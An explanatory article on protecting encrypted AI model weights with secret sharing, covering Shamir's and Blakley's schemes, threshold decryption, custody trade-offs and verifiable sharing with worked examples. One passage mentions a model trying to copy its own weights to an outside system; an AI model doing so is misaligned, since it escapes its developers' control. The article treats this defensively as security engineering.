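# Secret sharing for encrypted AI model weights and other sensitive model files

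## Why divide the key to a model

Secret sharing divides a piece of information among several holders so that any large enough group can rebuild it and any smaller group learns nothing about it. Adi Shamir and George Blakley invented it independently in 1979. It suits secrets that are dangerous in the wrong hands and disastrous to lose, and cryptographic keys are the standard example. A company that builds AI models, or a group of governments that distrust one another, could encrypt a model's files and divide the key so that opening them takes, say, three of five key-holders acting together.

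The files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that determine what it does. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model without any limits or monitoring that the developer had placed on it. A thief also avoids the cost of training, which is far higher than the cost of using the model. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (about 750 words) for someone who already has the weights.

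Developers also have reason to protect checkpoints (snapshots of the weights saved during training), hazardous training data, and models that researchers deliberately made unsafe in order to study them. Here, "model artefact" means any of these. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of controls against the most capable state attackers, also counts a laboratory's research software among its critical assets.

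### A large file and a small key

Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft, and the owner cannot recall the copy once it is out. RAND counted one known case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Copying is also quick. RAND put the weights of leading models at a terabyte or more, and a ten-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer a terabyte in less than 15 minutes.

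A large model can still be hard to steal if the link is slow. One of RAND's suggestions is a server that holds the weights and can send out only 400 kilobytes an hour. At that rate, a terabyte takes about 285 years. A thief could shorten this by copying a less precise version of each number, or only part of the model. RAND advises assuming that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the file, which still leaves decades.

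Encryption at rest, which means encrypting the stored file, is the more familiar defence. Software generates a random data key, typically 32 bytes long, and uses it to scramble the file into ciphertext, which a thief cannot read without the key. RAND asks for this even at its lowest level of security, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, part of a 2026 guide, repeats the advice for weights in storage and in transit.

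The owner now has to protect the key, which is harder in one respect because the key is so small. The throttled link that would take centuries to transfer a terabyte would transfer 32 bytes in under a third of a second. An employee could also copy the key onto paper as 64 characters.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe a recent file format, *CryptoTensors*, that encrypts each block of a model's weights with its own random key and then encrypts all those keys with a master key. They regard the resulting file as safe to post on a public website. Their threat model assumes that the attacker has the whole file and that a trustworthy service holds the master key and decides who gets it. They don't cover how to protect that service, which is reasonable for a paper about file formats, but the secrecy of the weights then depends entirely on it.

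If the only copy of the key is lost, the encrypted model becomes permanently unreadable. Keeping copies in five safes guards against this, but a burglar then needs to break into only one of them to get the key. Secret sharing addresses both risks by putting in each safe a share of the key that is useless alone.

### Who a divided key stops

If any three of the five shares can rebuild the key, an outside thief who breaches one store gets only random-looking digits that contain no information about the key. The same is true for a dishonest employee who holds one share and for anyone who bribes or threatens that employee.

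In RAND's account, a recruiter can pose as a campaigner for a cause the target believes in, ask for a small irregular favour, and then threaten to expose it. Dividing the key looks worthwhile against this tactic because the attacker must succeed three times without anyone raising the alarm in between, though it doesn't make people harder to blackmail.

A chief executive or a government acting alone is harder to guard against. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes access granted with the cooperation of a company's own leaders and the military takeover of a site. Dividing the key protects against a chief executive only if the custodians (the people or institutions that hold shares) can refuse to cooperate and keep their jobs. Five officers whom one person can dismiss and replace offer little more protection than a single custodian. To protect against a government, at least three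 of the five shares must be held beyond its reach, or it can seize or compel the handover of enough shares at home.

Thiergart and colleagues add a less familiar insider, the model itself, which might try to copy its own weights to an outside system. This changes little for key custody. A model that obtains an administrator's password has that administrator's powers, so the question of what one administrator could do alone covers this case too.

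A divided key does not protect a model that is already decrypted and running. A chip has to read the weights to compute with them, and Thiergart and colleagues state that sensitive data must exist unencrypted during computation, which makes the chips a target. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) contrasts model weights with the root keys used to vouch for websites' identities. Root keys can be kept offline, under guard and divided by Shamir's method, but nearly all the usefulness of model weights comes from having them online. A commercial model therefore sits decrypted on many machines around the clock, and anyone who breaks into one of those machines can get the weights without the custodians' shares of the key. Encrypted computation, and chips that prove what software they run before receiving a key, reduce this risk but have drawbacks. A divided key is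 better suited to files that are rarely in use, such as retired models, backups, old checkpoints, and dangerous research models between experiments.

Attackers and competitors can also get around the protected file. An attacker can steal a forgotten second copy from a researcher's server, however well the first is protected. A competitor can train a new model on the old one's answers (distillation). The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reported accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models, on which DeepSeek had not commented. Researchers can also pass on the know-how behind a model in conversation. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out that a company can gather its weights on a few guarded servers but cannot do the same with what its researchers know. They also report that the computing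 power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, so others need steadily less computing power to match a protected model.

### Three of five officers, three ways

There are quite different ways to require that three people agree. For example, a laboratory might have one encrypted model and five officers, any three of whom may authorise its use. A system administrator who is not one of the five runs the servers.

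In secret sharing, a machine called the dealer generates the data key, encrypts the model, computes five shares of the key, gives one to each officer and erases the key. The whole key then exists nowhere until three officers bring their shares to one machine, which rebuilds the key and decrypts the file. So the key exists whole on the dealer at the start and on the recovery machine at every opening.

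Between openings, the administrator can copy or delete the ciphertext but cannot read it. During an opening, an administrator who controls the recovery machine can save the key with a few lines of hidden software, then decrypt the model later without any officer's consent. Encrypting the model again under a new key does not prevent this if the administrator kept a copy of the old ciphertext.

In **threshold decryption**, the officers never bring their shares together. Each officer's device performs part of the decryption and sends out only the result. In a version with two holders, both needed, the private key is *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂, with one part on each device. The public key is *g*ᵈ, where *g* is a fixed public number, and all the arithmetic is modulo a large prime. To encrypt a data key, software picks a random number *r*, stores *g*ʳ beside the ciphertext, and masks the data key with (*g*ᵈ)ʳ.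 To decrypt it, the first device computes (*g*ʳ) to the power *d*₁ and the second computes (*g*ʳ) to the power *d*₂. Multiplying the two results gives *g* to the power *rd*, which is the mask. Nobody has computed *d*, and cryptographers believe that recovering it from these numbers is infeasible at the sizes in use. Shamir's construction extends the method to any three of five holders.

The private key never exists whole during use, and if the devices generate it jointly, it never exists whole at all. The data key, however, appears whole on the machine that decrypts the model, because a terabyte file still needs an ordinary fast cipher. An administrator who controls that machine can therefore steal this model's data key during an approved opening, just as with secret sharing. But the administrator cannot get the private key, which would unlock every other artefact the laboratory has encrypted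 under the same public key. This advantage is slight for a laboratory with one file to protect but considerable for one with hundreds of checkpoints, each with its own data key, because three officers can open one checkpoint and leave the rest locked.

**Multi-party approval.** A key-management service stores the whole data key and is programmed to release it when three of the five officers click "approve". This is the most convenient arrangement, because an officer who loses a password gets a new one and the model can be in use within minutes.

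The whole key exists all the time, though, and the three-officer rule protects it only if the administrator can't bypass the rule. An administrator who can edit the rule, enrol three invented officers, restore the service from a backup or read its memory needs no one's approval. RAND, which asks for two approvers for changes to sensitive code, says it is critical that nobody can bypass this requirement. It lists an emergency "force submit" button and direct access to the underlying files as ways people bypass it. Moving the key into a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that can check the approvals itself, removes many of these options. But the key is still whole inside the device, and the laboratory now relies on the manufacturer and whoever configured the device.

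Official language often blurs the difference between splitting a key and requiring several people to approve its use. A laboratory can meet the dual-authorisation control in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues with either "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". It could therefore use a key that no single person can assemble, or keep the key whole and require two signatures to release it. Asking where the key is when nobody is using it helps to establish which kind of joint control a model is under.

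### Secrecy, recovery and destruction

The owner of a divided key wants to prevent any small group from opening the model, while still being able to open it after some shares are lost. The owner may also want to destroy the model one day, which means making sure that nobody can ever rebuild the key.

One number governs all of these: the threshold *t*, the number of shares needed for recovery out of the *n* issued. Any *t* custodians form a quorum, able to open the model. Any *n* − *t* + 1 form a blocking group, able to make recovery impossible by withholding or destroying their shares, since too few are then left. With five shares the choices are these:

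| Threshold | Dishonest custodians who still learn nothing | Lost shares the owner can survive | Shares to destroy to make the key unrecoverable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 of 5 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 of 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

The size of a quorum and the size of a blocking group always add up to *n* + 1, so requiring one more custodian to open the model means one fewer can destroy it. At five of five, one resentful officer or one house fire can make the model permanently unrecoverable. Whether that is a flaw depends on whether the owner is more afraid of the model leaking or being lost. Issuing more shares eases the conflict. With five of nine, opening and blocking each take five people, and the owner can lose four shares and still recover the model. But nine people then have to look after a share for years, and an attacker has nine people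 to approach.

The last column of the table is correct only if no other copies of the shares, the key or the decrypted model exist. If a custodian photographed a share before burning it, the share can still be used. Every backup made to protect the key against accidents must also be found and destroyed, and anyone with a decrypted copy of the model doesn't need the key. RAND's highest security level includes an "irrecoverable key policy" that rules out any alternative way of retrieving keys. This helps with secrecy and destruction, but an owner who loses too many shares can no longer decrypt the model.

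These aims rest on different kinds of evidence. A mathematical proof shows that two shares out of five reveal nothing about the key, however much computing power the attacker has, provided that the dealer was honest and its random numbers were truly random. Engineers can measure the overhead of protecting weights while a model runs. The best evidence on whether custodians keep their shares safe, turn up when called and refuse when they should comes from the record of institutions that have used divided keys and from reports of what went wrong. That record has gaps. Many of the national-security experts whom RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

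Security standards are evidence of what informed people recommend, which is weaker than evidence that the recommendations work. RAND based its levels on interviews with 32 experts, who agreed on the basics but disagreed about the highest levels. Some thought the middle level was enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the strongest attackers. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is at version 0.1. The most ambitious proposals, such as having rival governments jointly hold the key to a dangerous model, are so far supported only by argument.

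## How Shamir's scheme works and what is proved about it

The simplest way to divide a key requires every custodian to take part in recovering it. It uses arithmetic modulo a fixed number. Modulo 97, for example, counting goes from 96 back to 0, so 60 + 50 makes 13. Suppose the secret is 42 and there are three custodians. The dealer picks two numbers from 0 to 96 at random, say 80 and 33, and gives one to each of the first two custodians. The third custodian gets 26, which brings the total to 42 because 80 + 33 + 26 = 139 = 97 + 42.

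All three custodians can add their numbers to get 42, but any two of them learn nothing about the secret. The holders of 80 and 26 know that the secret is 9 more than the missing share. That share is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 96, so the secret is too. The same method works for a 32-byte key, with long strings of random bits in place of the small numbers.

When a key is split with random masks and the shares are kept in separate safes, a thief must rob every safe to get the key, but losing any one share destroys it. Karnin, Greene and Hellman (1983), in *On Secret Sharing Systems*, called this risk of loss the "silverfish threat", after an insect that eats the punch cards on which people then stored keys. Full copies kept in several safes have the opposite weakness, since a thief needs to rob only one. A cryptographers' association lost the result of an election in 2025 because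 a share went missing.

The owner could get round this by making a separate set of masks for every group that should be able to open the model. With a 3-of-5 rule there are ten groups of three, and each officer belongs to six of them, so each officer looks after six numbers. The count rises quickly with more people. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) opens with a textbook puzzle about eleven scientists who want to padlock a cabinet so that any six of them can open it and any five cannot. For every group of five, they need a lock that none of the five can open and everyone else can. They would need 462 locks and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas Shamir's scheme gives each scientist one number.

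### Shares as points on a curve

Two points determine a straight line, and three points at different positions determine a parabola. In general, *t* points determine a polynomial of degree at most *t* − 1. Shamir makes the secret the height of such a curve at *x* = 0 and gives each custodian a different point on it. For a *t*-of-*n* scheme, the dealer does the following:

1. Choose a prime number *p* larger than both the secret *s* and the number of custodians *n*. All the arithmetic is modulo *p*, which can be public.
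2. Pick *t* − 1 random numbers from 0 to *p* − 1 and use them as the coefficients *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on in *q*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … , up to the power *t* − 1.
3. Give custodian 1 the value *q*(1), custodian 2 the value *q*(2), and so on up to *q*(*n*).
4. Erase the secret and the coefficients.

In a 3-of-5 example with *p* = 97, a secret of 42, and random coefficients 15 and 7, the polynomial is 42 + 15*x* + 7*x*².

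| Custodian (*x*) | 42 + 15*x* + 7*x*² | Share (remainder after dividing by 97) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 100 | 3 |
| 3 | 150 | 53 |
| 4 | 214 | 20 |
| 5 | 292 | 1 |

The scheme would not be secure without the remainders. In ordinary arithmetic, custodian 2 would hold 100, which is the secret plus 2*a*₁ + 4*a*₂. Those two terms are always even, so custodian 2 would know that the secret is even. The remainder, 3, does not reveal whether the secret is even or odd.

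Now suppose custodians 1, 3 and 5 meet to recover the secret. They could solve for all three coefficients, but they only need the height at *x* = 0, and a formula called Lagrange interpolation gives it directly. It multiplies each share by a weight and adds up the results. A custodian's weight is the product, over each other custodian present, of that other custodian's number divided by the difference between the two numbers:

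- Custodian 1: 3/(3 − 1) × 5/(5 − 1) = 15/8
- Custodian 3: 1/(1 − 3) × 5/(5 − 3) = −5/4
- Custodian 5: 1/(1 − 5) × 3/(3 − 5) = 3/8

Fractions have whole-number equivalents in this arithmetic. Dividing by 8 is the same as multiplying by 85, because 8 × 85 = 680, which is one more than 7 × 97. Every number except 0 has such a multiplier when the modulus is prime, which is why the dealer needs a prime. The three weights become 14, 23 and 61. The custodians compute 14 × 64 + 23 × 53 + 61 × 1 = 2176, and 2176 is 22 × 97 + 42, so the secret is 42. Any other three custodians would use different weights and get the same answer.

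### Why two shares reveal nothing

Suppose that only custodians 1 and 3 conspire. Their shares of 64 and 53 give them two equations modulo 97:

- *s* + *a*₁ + *a*₂ = 64
- *s* + 3*a*₁ + 9*a*₂ = 53

There are three unknowns, so the conspirators can try any secret they like and solve for the coefficients. The solution is always *a*₁ = 31*s* + 71 and *a*₂ = 65*s* + 90. Here are a few of the 97 possibilities:

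| Guessed secret | *a*₁ | *a*₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71 | 90 |
| 1 | 5 | 58 |
| 42 | 15 | 7 |
| 43 | 46 | 72 |
| 96 | 40 | 25 |

Each guess matches exactly one pair of coefficients, and the dealer was equally likely to pick any of the 9,409 pairs, so nothing distinguishes the true secret from the other guesses.

Lecture notes by Villar prove this for any threshold. For any group of at most *t* − 1 conspirators, there is a polynomial *Z*(*x*), of degree at most *t* − 1, that equals 0 at each of their positions and 1 at *x* = 0. For custodians 1 and 3 it is 1 + 31*x* + 65*x*². Adding *Z* to the dealer's polynomial leaves the conspirators' shares unchanged and raises the secret by one. Adding it repeatedly takes the secret through every possible value.

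Any *t* − 1 shares fit every possible secret equally well. For any given secret, the dealer chooses among *p* to the power *t* − 1 polynomials with equal probability, and exactly one of them produces a particular set of *t* − 1 shares. The chance of seeing those shares is therefore the same whatever the secret is, so they reveal nothing about it. Cryptographers call this perfect secrecy. It does not depend on any problem being hard to compute, so faster computers will not weaken it.

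Having too few shares leaves an attacker's odds of guessing the data key unchanged, but those odds may have been good to begin with. If faulty software could only have generated a million different keys, a thief with the ciphertext can try them all without any shares. The ciphertext also has weaker protection than the shares do. Someone with unlimited computing power could in principle try every 32-byte key on the encrypted model until one worked. Nobody can come near doing this in practice, but that protection depends on the strength of the cipher, which cryptographers have tested at length but not proved.

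### What the proof assumes

The coefficients must be truly random. Schneier on Security's *Sharing Secrets Among Friends* warns that the scheme is otherwise only as good as its random number generator. If a bug made the dealer's software pick *a*₂ only from 0 to 9, custodians 1 and 3 could narrow the 97 possible secrets to ten: 21, 24, 27 and so on up to 48. Even a rule that *a*₂ must not be 0, meant to ensure that the curve is a parabola, would let them rule out one of the 97.

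The dealer must also use fresh coefficients for every secret. If the dealer shared a second key, 50, with the same coefficients, 15 and 7, custodian 1 would hold 64 for the first key and 72 for the second, and could subtract them to learn that the keys differ by 8. Once the custodians had opened one of the two models and learned its key, any one of them could calculate the other key alone.

The remaining assumptions, listed in *Distributed Protocols*, a set of university notes, are that the dealer is trusted, the shares travel securely, and the custodians who come to recover the secret are honest. The basic scheme has no defence against a dealer who keeps a copy of the key or hands out points that don't lie on one curve. If custodian 5 brings a 2 instead of a 1, the formula gives 6 instead of 42, with no sign of an error. With an encrypted model, though, the custodians would soon notice,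 because the wrong key produces gibberish.

The proof also assumes that an attacker knows each share either completely or not at all. In practice an attacker might learn a little about every share, for example by measuring how much power the custodians' devices use. Nguyen (2026) studied what happens when one bit leaks from every share in *Local Leakage Resilience of Shamir Secret Sharing*. The result depends on the number system used. Much software uses number systems whose size is a power of two, because these suit computers. In these systems, one well-chosen bit from each of *t* shares is enough to reveal one bit of the secret. With some choices of size and threshold, one bit from every share reveals the whole secret.

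Shamir's scheme resists leakage better when its arithmetic is modulo a prime. Nguyen proved that leaking one bit per share then reveals almost nothing about the secret if the threshold is at least half the number of shares, or very slightly less. The best earlier result needed a threshold of about two-thirds. A month later, *An Explicit Below Half Threshold Bound for the Local Leakage Resilience* (2026) lowered the required threshold to 48.9%. Both theorems apply only when the number of shares is large enough, so neither guarantees anything for a committee of five.

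### How large a share must be

A share in Shamir's scheme is as long as the secret, and Karnin and colleagues proved that no scheme with perfect secrecy can have shorter shares. A counting argument shows why. Suppose two custodians in a 3-of-5 scheme have pooled their shares. All 97 secrets are still possible. Adding a third share determines the secret, so each of the 97 secrets requires a different third share. The third share must therefore have at least 97 possible values. Any of the five custodians could be the third, so the same is true of every share.

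Five shares of a 32-byte key take up only 160 bytes. Five shares of a one-terabyte model would take up five terabytes, which is a good reason to encrypt the file and divide only the key. Large files can also be divided using less storage, but with a weaker guarantee. Shamir suggested cutting a long secret into blocks and sharing each block separately. The prime must still be larger than the number of custodians, but a 16-bit prime allows about 64,000.

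### Who can open and who can destroy

A blocking group of *n* − *t* + 1 custodians can make recovery impossible by destroying their shares, because only *t* − 1 shares are then left. The secrecy proof applies to those remaining shares. If three of five custodians burn their shares, the other two are in the same position as the two conspirators above, with every key still equally likely, provided that no copies of the burned shares exist.

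The last two columns of this table roughly show how the choice of scheme affects the risks of loss and theft. They are calculated for a period in which each share has a 10% chance of being lost and, separately, a 10% chance of being stolen, assuming that what happens to one share doesn't affect the others.

| Scheme | Quorum | Blocking group | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that a thief gets the key |
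|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-3 | 3 | 1 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 2-of-3 | 2 | 2 | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 | 0.86% | 0.86% |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 | 0.83% | 0.006% |

A single copy in one safe would have a 10% chance of being lost and a 10% chance of being stolen. The 3-of-3 scheme protects very well against theft but makes loss almost three times as likely as with the single safe. Going from 3-of-5 to 6-of-9 leaves the risk of loss about the same and makes theft more than a hundred times less likely, but six custodians must then take part in every opening. These figures understate the risks of all four schemes because real shares don't fail independently. One fire can destroy every share in a building, and one court order can reach every custodian in a country.

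Shamir recommended *n* = 2*t* − 1, as in 2-of-3 and 3-of-5, where opening and blocking take the same number of people. He thought thresholds could let mutually suspicious people cooperate without giving each of them a veto, since a large enough majority can act and a large enough minority can block it. If the threshold is above half of *n*, any two quorums also share at least one member. In a 2-of-5 scheme, by contrast, two custodians could open the model without the other three knowing, and two of those three could do the same.

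### Blakley's planes

George Blakley published a different construction in June 1979, five months before Shamir's paper appeared. For a threshold of three, the secret is one coordinate of a point in three-dimensional space, and each share is a plane through that point. Two planes meet in a line, and the secret coordinate can normally take any value along it. A third plane intersects the line at the point, which determines the secret. Higher thresholds use spaces with more dimensions.

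Only one coordinate of the point can serve as the secret, because each custodian knows a plane that contains the point and so knows more about the whole point than an outsider does. Describing a plane in three dimensions also takes three numbers, so these shares are three times as long as Shamir's. And planes picked at random might not meet in a single point. Karnin and colleagues showed how to choose the shares so that they always do, and found that Shamir's polynomials, which are simpler to use, are a special case of their method.

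### Rules beyond a simple count

When some custodians should count more than others, Shamir's solution is to give them more shares. In his example, the threshold is three shares, and a company's president holds three, each vice-president two and each executive one. Any three executives can then reconstruct the secret, as can a vice-president with one executive, or the president alone.

The number of shares a party holds can be a misleading measure of its power, however. Suppose a laboratory and a regulator hold two shares each and an auditor holds one. With a threshold of three, any two of them can open the model, so the auditor has as much power as the others. With a threshold of four, the laboratory and the regulator must both agree, and the auditor's share never makes a difference. Writing out which groups can open the model is safer than judging by the number of shares.

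Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, objected that Shamir's method makes the most senior people look after the most secret information, and described schemes in which everyone holds a single share of the same size. This mattered more when officers had to memorise their codes. For a small committee today, the extra shares take up only a few dozen bytes, though whoever holds three of them is still a more tempting target. Share size becomes a problem when voting weights are large, as when votes are proportional to shareholdings. Farràs and Guiot report in *Revisiting Beimel-Weinreb Weighted Threshold Secret Sharing Schemes* that the best known schemes with perfect secrecy often need long shares. Their scheme keeps shares short by publishing extra data, but it protects the secret only against attackers with limited computing power.

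Some rules for who can recover a secret cannot be expressed by giving each person a weight and setting a threshold. Benaloh and Leichter, in *Generalized Secret Sharing and Monotone Functions*, gave the example of four people, A, B, C and D, where A and B together can recover the secret, and so can C and D, but no other pair can. The combined weights of A and B must reach the threshold, and so must those of C and D, so all four weights add up to at least twice the threshold. But the combined weights of A and C must be below the threshold, and so must those of B and D, so the same four weights must also add up to less than twice the threshold, which is a contradiction.

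International agreements tend to need rules of this kind. Simmons imagined a treaty under which an action needs the consent of two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team, and additional Russians cannot replace a missing American. A dealer can enforce such a rule by sharing the secret twice. For a model held jointly by three institutions, the dealer first divides the key into three shares, any two of which recover it, and gives one to each institution. Each institution then treats its share as a new secret and divides it among five officers, any three of whom can rebuild it.

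Opening the model now takes at least six of the fifteen officers, three from each of two institutions. A thief could hold nine officers' shares and still learn nothing, if five came from one institution and two from each of the others. Under a plain 6-of-15 rule, one institution's five officers would need only one outsider to open the model. Destroying the key also takes six officers, again three from each of two institutions, whereas under the plain rule it would take ten. The sizes of the quorum and the blocking group now add up to 12 instead of *n* + 1, or 16, so the owner has to work out each one separately.

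Each officer still holds one share the size of the key, and each institution can choose its own internal rule. Simmons, in *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, expected national teams to differ in this way. The drawback is that institutions cannot check whether the others follow their own rules. A director who rebuilds the institution's share once and keeps it can later use it without the five officers.

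Simmons also wanted shares that would be useless until someone activated them. He described a missile battery where any two of twelve officers could launch, but only after a superior commander sent them one more number. Nested sharing can do this too. The dealer splits the launch code into two random numbers, both needed to recover it, then gives one to the commander and divides the other among the officers with a 2-of-12 scheme. The officers can receive their shares by courier ahead of time, so the commander has only one short number to send in an emergency. The commander can't take that number back, so the launch code has to change after each alert. The owner of a model would likewise have to encrypt it again under a new key and destroy every copy of the old ciphertext.

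Secret sharing can enforce any rule about which groups can open the model, as long as adding people to a group that can open it never stops it from doing so. The crudest method is the one from the start of this section, with a separate set of masks for each group. No one yet knows how large the shares must be in the worst case. Williamson (2026), in *Secret Sharing at the Shannon Ceiling*, gave a proof, constructed mainly by ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, that some rules for *n* people force at least one share to be more than *n*/6 times as long as the secret. According to *Secret Sharing on Superconcentrator* (2023), shares in the best known general method grow exponentially with *n*. The gap between these two results hardly matters for key custody. With twelve custodians, no rule can have more than 924 groups that need every one of their members to open the model, so even the crudest method would give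 each custodian less than 30 kilobytes to store.

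## Large files, dishonest dealers and changing custodians

Shamir's scheme has four weaknesses as a way of guarding a model. Each share is as long as the secret. A dishonest dealer can hand out shares that don't work. The custodians have to assemble the whole key to use it, and a stolen share stays valid for as long as the key does. Cryptographers have found a remedy for each weakness and proved that it works. Most of these proofs, unlike Shamir's, assume that some calculation is too hard for the attacker.

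### Dividing a two-terabyte file

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, fills 2 TB. Splitting the weights into shares for five custodians takes 10 TB, because each share is as large as the original file. Splitting only the data key avoids this, but the custodians then depend on whoever stores the ciphertext, because a fire or a hostile administrator can destroy it while all five shares are safe. Giving every custodian a copy of the ciphertext removes this dependence but takes 10 TB again.

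In *Secret Sharing Made Short* (1993), Krawczyk showed how to divide the ciphertext as well. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the dealer cuts it into three equal parts, *E*₁, *E*₂ and *E*₃, and uses them as the coefficients of the polynomial *E*₁ + *E*₂*x* + *E*₃*x*². Custodian 1's fragment is the value at *x* = 1, custodian 2's is the value at *x* = 2, and so on. Each fragment is as long as one part, about 667 GB, and any three custodians can solve for all three parts. The polynomial contains no random numbers, so every fragment reveals some information about the ciphertext. This is harmless as long as the ciphertext can't be read without the data key, which the dealer divides by Shamir's method.

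| Method (3-of-5) | Each custodian stores | Total storage | What stops someone with two custodians' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shamir's scheme applied to the weights | 2 TB | 10 TB | Perfect secrecy |
| One central ciphertext, divided key | 32 bytes | 2 TB + 160 bytes | The cipher, if the thief also has the ciphertext |
| A ciphertext copy for everyone, divided key | 2 TB + 32 bytes | 10 TB | The cipher |
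| Krawczyk's method | 667 GB + 32 bytes | 3.3 TB | The cipher, and a missing third of the ciphertext |

If two dishonest custodians could learn something about the model from what they hold, a thief with only the ciphertext could learn it too. The thief could cut the ciphertext into fragments and make up two random numbers to replace the key shares, since two real shares look exactly like random numbers. The thief would then have broken the cipher. Krawczyk's method is therefore as secure as the cipher, provided the custodians return the right fragments. To catch a false fragment, Krawczyk suggested that the dealer sign each one, or that the custodians keep short fingerprints of one another's fragments.

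In *Optimal Computational Secret Sharing* (2025), Aureliano, Cohen and D'Oliveira made the shares slightly smaller by using pieces of the ciphertext in place of the random coefficients that hide the key. They proved that, under mild assumptions about the cipher, no scheme of this kind can produce smaller shares. For a 1,024-bit secret in a 2-of-3 scheme, their shares take 640 bits, compared with 768 for Krawczyk's and 1,024 for Shamir's, but for the two-terabyte model the saving over Krawczyk's scheme is only 21 bytes per custodian.

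Encryption hides the weights but does not always stop someone from changing them. With many common ciphers, flipping one bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted file, so an administrator who can't read a model could still sabotage it. Authenticated encryption adds a short tag, typically 16 bytes, which the software computes from the ciphertext and the key. Nobody without the key can alter the file and produce a matching tag, so the software detects the change and refuses to decrypt. AES-GCM, a widely used version, can encrypt only about 69 GB at a time. A 2 TB model therefore needs at least 30 separately tagged pieces, numbered so that nobody can swap or drop one unnoticed.

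### Ciphertext that a thief already has

Dividing only the key replaces perfect secrecy with computational secrecy, which lasts only as long as attackers lack the methods or computing power to break the cipher. If someone found a serious flaw in the cipher in twenty years, a thief who had copied the ciphertext could read it without any shares, and encrypting the model again with a better cipher would not protect that copy. Krawczyk's method limits the damage if the thief has robbed only two of the five custodians, because two fragments hold at most two-thirds of the information in the file.

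Nobody has come close to breaking the standard cipher, AES with a 32-byte key, and cryptographers expect it to withstand quantum computers. Most models will also be obsolete in twenty years, but hazardous training data, such as a description of how to make a pathogen, might not be.

Dividing the file itself removes this risk, and storage for a single model is cheap, since 10 TB fits on one hard drive. But the dealer also needs 4 TB of truly random numbers, two for every number in the file. Krawczyk pointed out that most systems with theoretically perfect secrecy lose it in practice, because they stretch a short random seed with software or send the shares over an encrypted link. To keep perfect secrecy, couriers would have to carry the disks. Custodians would have to bring 6 TB of shares together on one machine each time they opened the file, and to destroy a share, a custodian would have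 to wipe a disk instead of burning a slip of paper. This could be worthwhile for a few exceptionally dangerous files, but a laboratory with hundreds of checkpoints would do better to divide keys.

### Checking the dealer's work

A laboratory that has promised that any three of five outside custodians can open a model could secretly prevent this by sending them five random numbers. Each would look like a real share, so the custodians would discover the fraud only when they needed the key. The laboratory could also choose shares that let some groups of three recover the key but not others. Feldman (1987) explained in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing* that signing the shares doesn't help, because a signature shows who issued a share but not whether it is consistent with the others.

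Feldman's solution is for the dealer to publish the polynomial in a disguised form. It relies on a public number *g* and a large prime *P*. Raising *g* to a power modulo *P* is easy, but working back from the result to the power, which is called finding a discrete logarithm, is infeasible for large numbers. For the polynomial *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*², the dealer publishes *C*₀, *C*₁ and *C*₂, which are *g* raised to the powers *s*, *a*₁ and *a*₂. Custodian *i*, who holds the share *y*, then checks that

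*g*ʸ = *C*₀ × *C*₁ⁱ × (*C*₂ⁱ)ⁱ (modulo *P*).

Multiplying powers of *g* adds the exponents, so the right-hand side is *g* to the power *s* + *a*₁*i* + *a*₂*i*². The two sides match only if the share lies on the published curve.

In the earlier 3-of-5 example, the polynomial was 42 + 15*x* + 7*x*² modulo 97, and the five shares were 64, 3, 53, 20 and 1. For this example, *g* = 16 and *P* = 389 are suitable because the powers of 16 modulo 389 repeat every 97 steps. The dealer publishes 25, 278 and 171. Custodian 2, who holds 3, calculates that 16³ and 25 × 278² × 171⁴ are both 206 modulo 389. If the dealer had sent 4 instead, the custodian would have calculated 16⁴, which is 184, and the two values would not have matched.

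Custodians can use the same equation to detect a false share at recovery. In that example, custodian 5 brought a 2 instead of a 1, and the group got the wrong key and couldn't tell whose share was false. With Feldman's numbers, anyone can work out that 16 to the power of custodian 5's share should be 16. A share of 2 gives 256, so the others can reject it and call another custodian. If all five custodians came, a committee this small could recover the key without Feldman's check by trying each of the ten possible groups of three until the authentication tag matched. If only one share was false, four of the ten groups would work. If only three custodians came, they would know that something was wrong but not which share was false. Feldman's check is most valuable when the dealer hands out the shares, because the custodians can still insist on new ones.

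This check confirms only that the custodians' shares are consistent with one another. The dealer may have kept a copy of the key, the key may not open the file, and the file may not contain the model. The custodians can rule out the last two possibilities by opening the model once on a machine they trust and then having it encrypted again under a new key.

Publishing *C*₀ also weakens secrecy. In the small example, anyone could raise 16 to each of the 97 possible secrets until the result was 25. Nobody could do this with a random 32-byte key, but a large quantum computer could find discrete logarithms by a much faster method. An attacker who had saved the ciphertext and the dealer's published numbers could then calculate the data key without breaking the cipher.

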